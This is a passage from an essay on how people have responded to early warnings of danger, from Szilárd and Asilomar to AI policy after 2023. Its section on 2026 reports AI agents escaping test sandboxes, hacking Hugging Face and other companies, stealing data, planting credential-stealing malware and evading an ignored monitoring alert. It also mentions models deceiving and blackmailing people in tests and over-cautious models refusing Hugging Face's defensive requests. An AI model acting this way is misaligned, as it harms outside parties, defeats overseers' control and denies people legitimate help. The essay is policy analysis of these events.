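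Szilárd kept trying, and in 1940 he persuaded colleagues to withhold several papers, including one whose author hadn't realised that it pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that it wouldn't, and chose a much rarer material that they could never get enough of. That June, as the German army overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government help.

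Physicists took about six years to accept a measure they could introduce in weeks. Szilárd's early work helped, because Breit had learned of the problem from Szilárd and his friend Eugene Wigner and used a similar plan. But most physicists changed their minds only when the war left them little choice, and by then the number of neutrons was public.

Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much, since the Germans were far behind for other reasons. His most famous warning was the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. An article in Physics World credits the letter with leading to the Manhattan Project, but Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Szilárd did not prevent the development of nuclear weapons.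 Like the people who later founded AI companies because they feared AI, he responded to the danger partly by urging his own side to get there first.

### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had much less notice of the possible dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, begins in 1972, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him this was outrageously dangerous because the bacteria might spread cancer. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and stopped.

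At a meeting in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and in July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some experiments. Everyone observed the halt, including those who disagreed with it. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment and ruled out a few experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of funding.

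This is probably the best historical example for people who favour waiting. Grace found no evidence that anyone foresaw the technology many years ahead, and one of the organisers, David Baltimore, recalled that people at the conference spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Yet they had arranged a worldwide pause about a year after Boyer's talk.

But the precautions never faced a real test, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. One precaution was to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that wasn't supposed to survive outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than expected. Grace explains why partial protection might not have been enough. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of escape. People will have half as many stomach aches if that is all the organism causes, but if it destroys civilisation,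 the procedures will only delay the destruction by about a month.

Grace also doubts that the scientists would have given up a large part of their field if the evidence of danger had been stronger but still uncertain. They tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work. Many wanted to avoid government regulation, and a law professor frightened them on the last night with a talk about legal liability.

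The field was also small, and few companies were involved. Berg thinks publicly funded scientists need to unite with the public before companies get involved. It is too late for that with AI, because companies already build the most capable systems.

### Five other warnings

The table adds five cases to these two. The dates are approximate, since people rarely all accept a danger at the same moment.

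| Danger | First serious warning | Broad acceptance | Working countermeasure | What early work contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German use of nuclear research | 1934 | 1940 | Censorship, 1940 | A plan and a network of contacts |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1974 | Guidelines, 1975–76 | Very little |
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1974 | 1985–87 | Treaty, 1987 | The chemistry, and years of measurements |
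| Year-2000 computer problem | 1971 | About 1996 | Repairs, by the end of 1999 | Little, because the remedy was simple |
| Asteroid impact | 1980 | About 1994 | Survey of the largest, about 2011; deflection test, 2022 | Search methods and a catalogue |
| Pandemics | 2005 or earlier | 2005 on paper, 2020 in practice | Vaccines, December 2020 | Vaccine technology |
| Climate change | Early 1970s | 2001 | None complete | Cheaper solar and wind power |

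In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had confirmed what caused the hole. Agreeing to act that early would have been much harder without the earlier research on CFCs.

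Even though the ozone treaty succeeded, the ozone layer has been slow to recover. The UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 as the expected date of recovery over Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that this year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual weather, but that recovery is still on track. People can live with damage that lasts this long if it is eventually repaired.

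The programmer Robert Bemer warned of the year-2000 problem in 1971, but most organisations did nothing for another 25 years and still finished their repairs in time. Countries that spent little, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so people continue to argue about how much of the work was necessary.

People sometimes prepare for a danger that is not close, as they have with asteroids. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and by 2011 it had done so. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. The work was cheap by government standards, and nobody stood to profit from neglecting the danger.

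Governments had officially accepted the danger of a pandemic long before 2020. The United States published a national strategy in 2005, and in 2019 an international index ranked it and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then suffered heavily from Covid-19. Early research proved more useful than the plans. Scientists had spent decades on mRNA vaccines and had studied related viruses, so countries could begin giving people a tested vaccine 11 months after researchers published the new virus's genome. By then the virus had killed more than 1.5 million people.

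Climate change is the clearest case of an inadequate response despite a long warning. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) dates the first concern to the early 1970s and a strong scientific consensus to 2001, but global emissions are higher now than in 2001. Short tenures in government may be part of the reason. A report from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that American political appointees stay in office for about two years on average, while slow problems develop over decades.

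### When a late response is enough

Once most decision-makers accepted the danger, they needed no more than about three years to deal with nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the year-2000 problem. In all four cases somebody already knew roughly what to do. Physicists could stop publishing, biologists could stop certain experiments, manufacturers could replace CFCs, and programmers could rewrite dates. Cutting carbon emissions is taking decades because it means replacing most of the world's energy supply. By the earlier inequality, people can start late and still be ready in time if the lead time *L* is already short, as it was with Covid-19 because of earlier research.

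People are also more likely to act on a warning when they can see the harm. A picture of the ozone hole and the fear of skin cancer gave voters something definite to worry about. AI has already caused visible harm on a small scale, but a system that hides its aims might give no visible warning of the harm people fear most.

Agreements are easier to reach when fewer people have to join them. This helps somewhat with AI, because only a few companies build the most capable systems. But Szilárd needed agreement from only a handful of laboratories in friendly countries, and he failed because one refused.

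Cheap substitutes made the ozone treaty much easier to accept, since chemical companies could make money from other products. AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI that would earn them as much. With most of these earlier dangers, people could also survive a first mistake and learn from it. People can still repair a failed computer or a damaged ozone layer, but an AI that has taken control might prevent them from correcting the mistake.

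AI therefore clearly shares only one of these features, the small number of leading actors, and that number may grow as the technology gets cheaper. These features are a rough, untested guide because they come from seven cases whose outcomes are already known.

### Would the world's elites handle AI well?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked in 2013 whether the world's most powerful decision-makers would handle the creation of AI well without special efforts by people who worried about it. He set out an argument for hope, whose structure he owed to the researcher Carl Shulman:

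1. If visible signs precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. Their own lives will be at stake, which gives them a stronger motive than they have with climate change.
2. Visible signs are likely, because AI's performance in most fields improves smoothly.
3. The measures will probably work. Leaders can find the best experts, and early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

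Muehlhauser was not convinced, and in *Elites and AI*, a collection of other people's opinions, he gave his own answer as "probably not". He thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and gave the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as examples. He saw a more than 10% chance that no visible signs would come, and expected any safety measures to be insufficient. He also noted that many people who had believed AI was close had not taken safety very seriously.

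His second step now looks the strongest, since AI's progress has been highly visible. To test the first, MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled earlier problems. Sinick thought climate change a poor comparison, because most of its harm falls on poor people rather than those in power. The 2008 financial crisis worried him more, because it hurt many powerful people as well as businesses and workers, and the powerful still failed to prevent it. Senior officials ignored a regulator, Brooksley Born, who had warned about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the hope that policy-makers would succeed with AI. He relied mainly on one book, and he was generally optimistic.

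Much depends on whether self-interest will make people careful. Anna Salamon, a researcher at MIRI, argued in *Elites and AI* that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had won World War II with an atomic bomb. The economist James Miller doubted that this would restrain investors. He imagined a racehorse with poor odds and a note on the betting form that the world will end if it loses. A gambler should bet everything on that horse, because he either wins or has no use for the money. An investor in dangerous AI might likewise ignore the chance of extinction, since he would die in it wherever he had put his money. This reasoning fails if his own investment makes extinction noticeably more likely, so it applies better to small shareholders than to the head of a leading company.

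### Dangers that people forget

Judging humanity's record from famous cases is likely to give the wrong answer, because people remember disasters that happened, forget many that were prevented, and rarely count false alarms. Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers, of which 80 are false alarms, 15 are real but averted, and 5 cause disasters. People averted 15 of the 20 real dangers, a success rate of 75%. Someone who remembers only the disasters would put the rate at zero, and someone who counts the false alarms as successes would put it at 95%.

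False alarms are often hard to tell from averted disasters. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s that would kill hundreds of millions of people. Famines on that scale didn't happen, partly because plant breeders had been developing more productive crops since the 1940s. But his forecast may also simply have been wrong, so both sceptics and supporters of early work can use the example.

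AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe and unfamiliar problem decades in advance, with little support from other scientists and no way to check their progress. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and found no clear example, and none scored higher than Szilárd. The ratings are rough. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came second, partly because the survey dated the first documented resistance to penicillin to more than 20 years later, but hospitals were finding resistant bacteria in the 1940s.

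The search showed that people preparing for a danger usually had more chances to learn than one might expect. Even those preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts thought this could mean either that such chances are common and AI will offer them too, or that AI is unusual in offering so few. Paul Christiano expected AI developers to face a series of control problems, each only slightly harder than the last. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected safety work to appear to make progress until some system escaped control, and thought any last-minute effort by elites would probably come too late.

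Historical cases cannot settle this disagreement, because they include many dangers that killed some people and from which the survivors learned, but none that killed everyone. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, useful for its hints about danger but not as a map.

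## How people have responded to AI danger since 2023

Between 2000 and 2015, writers who wanted to leave AI to a later generation were counting on the people who now run AI companies and governments. Those people have had several years to respond. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the most capable systems, accepted the danger at least in words. They signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

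### Rules that wait for evidence

Few officials still argue that AI is too distant to regulate. People who favor waiting now usually argue that governments should restrict AI only after someone has shown that it does harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio led with the backing of 30 governments, describes the difficulty of deciding when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on thin evidence may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. If AI's abilities jump suddenly, it may then be too late to prevent the harm.

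In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the demand for evidence before regulating AI. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had delayed regulation for decades by asking for more research. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for evidence they have little reason to produce. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wanted the first rules to help people find and study risks, for instance by making developers register powerful models and report incidents.

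In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based rules in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for faults. The two groups differ over how much proof a restriction needs, but both want governments to start collecting evidence now.

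Holden Karnofsky, who had debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, promoted another way around the dilemma in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In an *if-then commitment*, a company or government decides in advance to take a certain precaution if AI shows a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can still agree on the response. Such commitments should shorten the delay *D* before people act, but they shorten the lead time *L* only if somebody has already built the precaution.

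The trigger also has to come early enough. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does, the ability will grow nearly sixfold during the work. Developers therefore have to start when it is at about a sixth of the dangerous level.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help somebody make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, or pause development if it couldn't do so in time. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined. This was a small version of the argument for waiting, since the company hoped that by the time AI reached those levels, the world would clearly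 see the dangers and governments would help.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went well at first. By May 2025, 20 months after publishing it, the company had put in place, at a reasonable cost, filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks.

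The thresholds proved much harder to use. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available before they finished. An if-then commitment can't save time if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. The first version of the policy also required a sixfold safety margin, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't confidently predict such margins with its methods, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

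On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding instead of making that promise.

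The promise had been weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version onwards, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still feared that competitors would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

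By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and the reviewers share many of its worries, but Anthropic's own review confirms the finding about Anthropic. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that the same four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military use since 2024.

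In November, Anthropic said it had met its acceleration threshold. Under its February policy, this committed the company to pursue the relevant goals on its non-binding list. That policy had replaced a stricter one, which would have required Anthropic, at a lower level of AI ability, to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

### Agents that left their tests

This year also brought the most concrete warning so far. In early summer, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It had reduced their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no internet access. The models went looking for the answers to the test problems instead of solving them. They exploited an unknown flaw in network software, reached a machine with an internet connection, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which they guessed might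 hold the answers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that an outside firm had mistakenly given the test environments internet access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and the code stole passwords or similar credentials from a security company that downloaded it. Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to cheat.

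| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The first of the Anthropic cases occurs, and nobody notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff decide not to stop the test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an attack by an autonomous system |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the attack |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
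| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three cases |
| Early August | OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclose more escapes |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| By mid-October | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of both |

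The June alert is the most troubling case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring tool had detected agents using a makeshift message board to move through OpenAI's network. The people who read the alert misjudged it, and Hugging Face announced the attack 19 days later. Their mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Monitoring tools raise many false alarms, and a team that stopped every test after an alert would get little done.

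The AI companies disclosed incidents fairly quickly once they knew about them, and one company's admission led to others. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. Anthropic had reported a fourth case by the end of September, and Meta had disclosed one of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

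Congress seemed to react within two days only because somebody had already started drafting a bill. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only those that happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

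European law may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption covers the tests. Lawmakers in both places had assumed that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when a company releases it.

### Calls to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. According to Wiblin, the paper had more than 1,350 signatures.

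The 2023 open letter asked for an immediate six-month pause, but no leading company paused. The employees asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, but they included people who would have to carry out the slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought it would be better to have a plan than to panic.

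In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. This was three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. As LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) describes it, his plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators get permanent access to each company's systems, as if they were employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on shared safety standards.
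3. Countries cooperate on the risks of more capable AI.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two require agreement from competitors or governments. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust authorities might not allow companies to coordinate their pace. Later that month, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Analysts interviewed for the same article suspected the companies were seeking public favour before the American elections and their own stock market listings.

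President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax, but on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply.

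It is too early to tell whether Amodei's call has slowed anything. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled mostly covers the months before his essay. But the pressure to continue has grown. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 19 November Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever.

The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which also organised the 2023 extinction statement, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Steven Pinker, who thinks such scenarios are preposterous. The list is therefore evidence that people who disagree about the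 danger share a distrust of Anthropic.

Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Amodei's list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but the list doesn't address the complaint about the promise to pause. Calvin had also objected that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

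On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing AI models. The groups rely partly on warnings from the companies' own executives, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act offers the best measurement of a legislative lead time, because each step has a public date.

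| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament and governments agree on the content | December 2023 | 32 |
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
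| Duties begin for most high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as machinery | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that might lead to AGI. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT's release made them seem urgent. It took about 44 months from that release before the Commission could enforce the rules, even though a bill was already under discussion. A government that started today and took equally long would finish in August 2030, only seven months before Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of AI research.

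The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026) explains that the European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon of the best models will grow more than 20-fold during a 16-month delay.

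A California state senator introduced an AI safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A milder law passed a year later and took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require models to pass any test before release. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

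The federal government has acted fastest, but its measures haven't lasted. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results. Trump cancelled the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable model because of its hacking abilities. Two weeks later, the government and Anthropic agreed that the model could return with a new safeguard.

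The safeguard also blocked some harmless requests. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it asked Anthropic's best models for help, but they refused because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model instead. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted by BTPM, blamed the White House's restrictions for making American models harder to use for defence. A countermeasure designed in two weeks may protect against one danger and make another worse.

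International agreement has barely begun. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an institute to test models, but it still has no dedicated AI law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact in 2027 as president of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham indicated that a British law should come after the international principles, so any such law will arrive at least four years after Bletchley, even if the talks succeed. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI only in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Archive*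 of newsletters.

### Adapting, or too slow

People who think society is adapting can point to how much has changed since 2023. Twelve companies have safety frameworks, several governments have laws, and outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and California now requires both. Visible faults also changed companies' behavior more than arguments had. Nobody paused after the 2023 letter, but two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had paused. The damage from the escapes was limited, so people could learn from them, much as Hanson expected.

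Others look at the same events and doubt that people are learning fast enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that secure containment will probably take years to develop, while AI's abilities are growing much faster. In July Stuart Russell told a UN conference that the alarms were already sounding, because AI systems had deceived and blackmailed people in tests. As Yudkowsky predicted, such signs haven't settled the argument. In the same month, Amodei treated the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down and Trump called the danger a hoax.

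The two sides mostly emphasise different measures. Companies have kept the easier ones, such as filters, published reports and tests by outsiders, and have often improved them. They have been much less reliable about promises that could put them behind their competitors. Anthropic admits in its review that government action on safety is "not something that is happening organically" as AI becomes more capable. Voters may change that, since in November's US elections they favoured candidates who support AI regulation. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January, and California took 19 months to pass a law that still lets a company release any model it likes.
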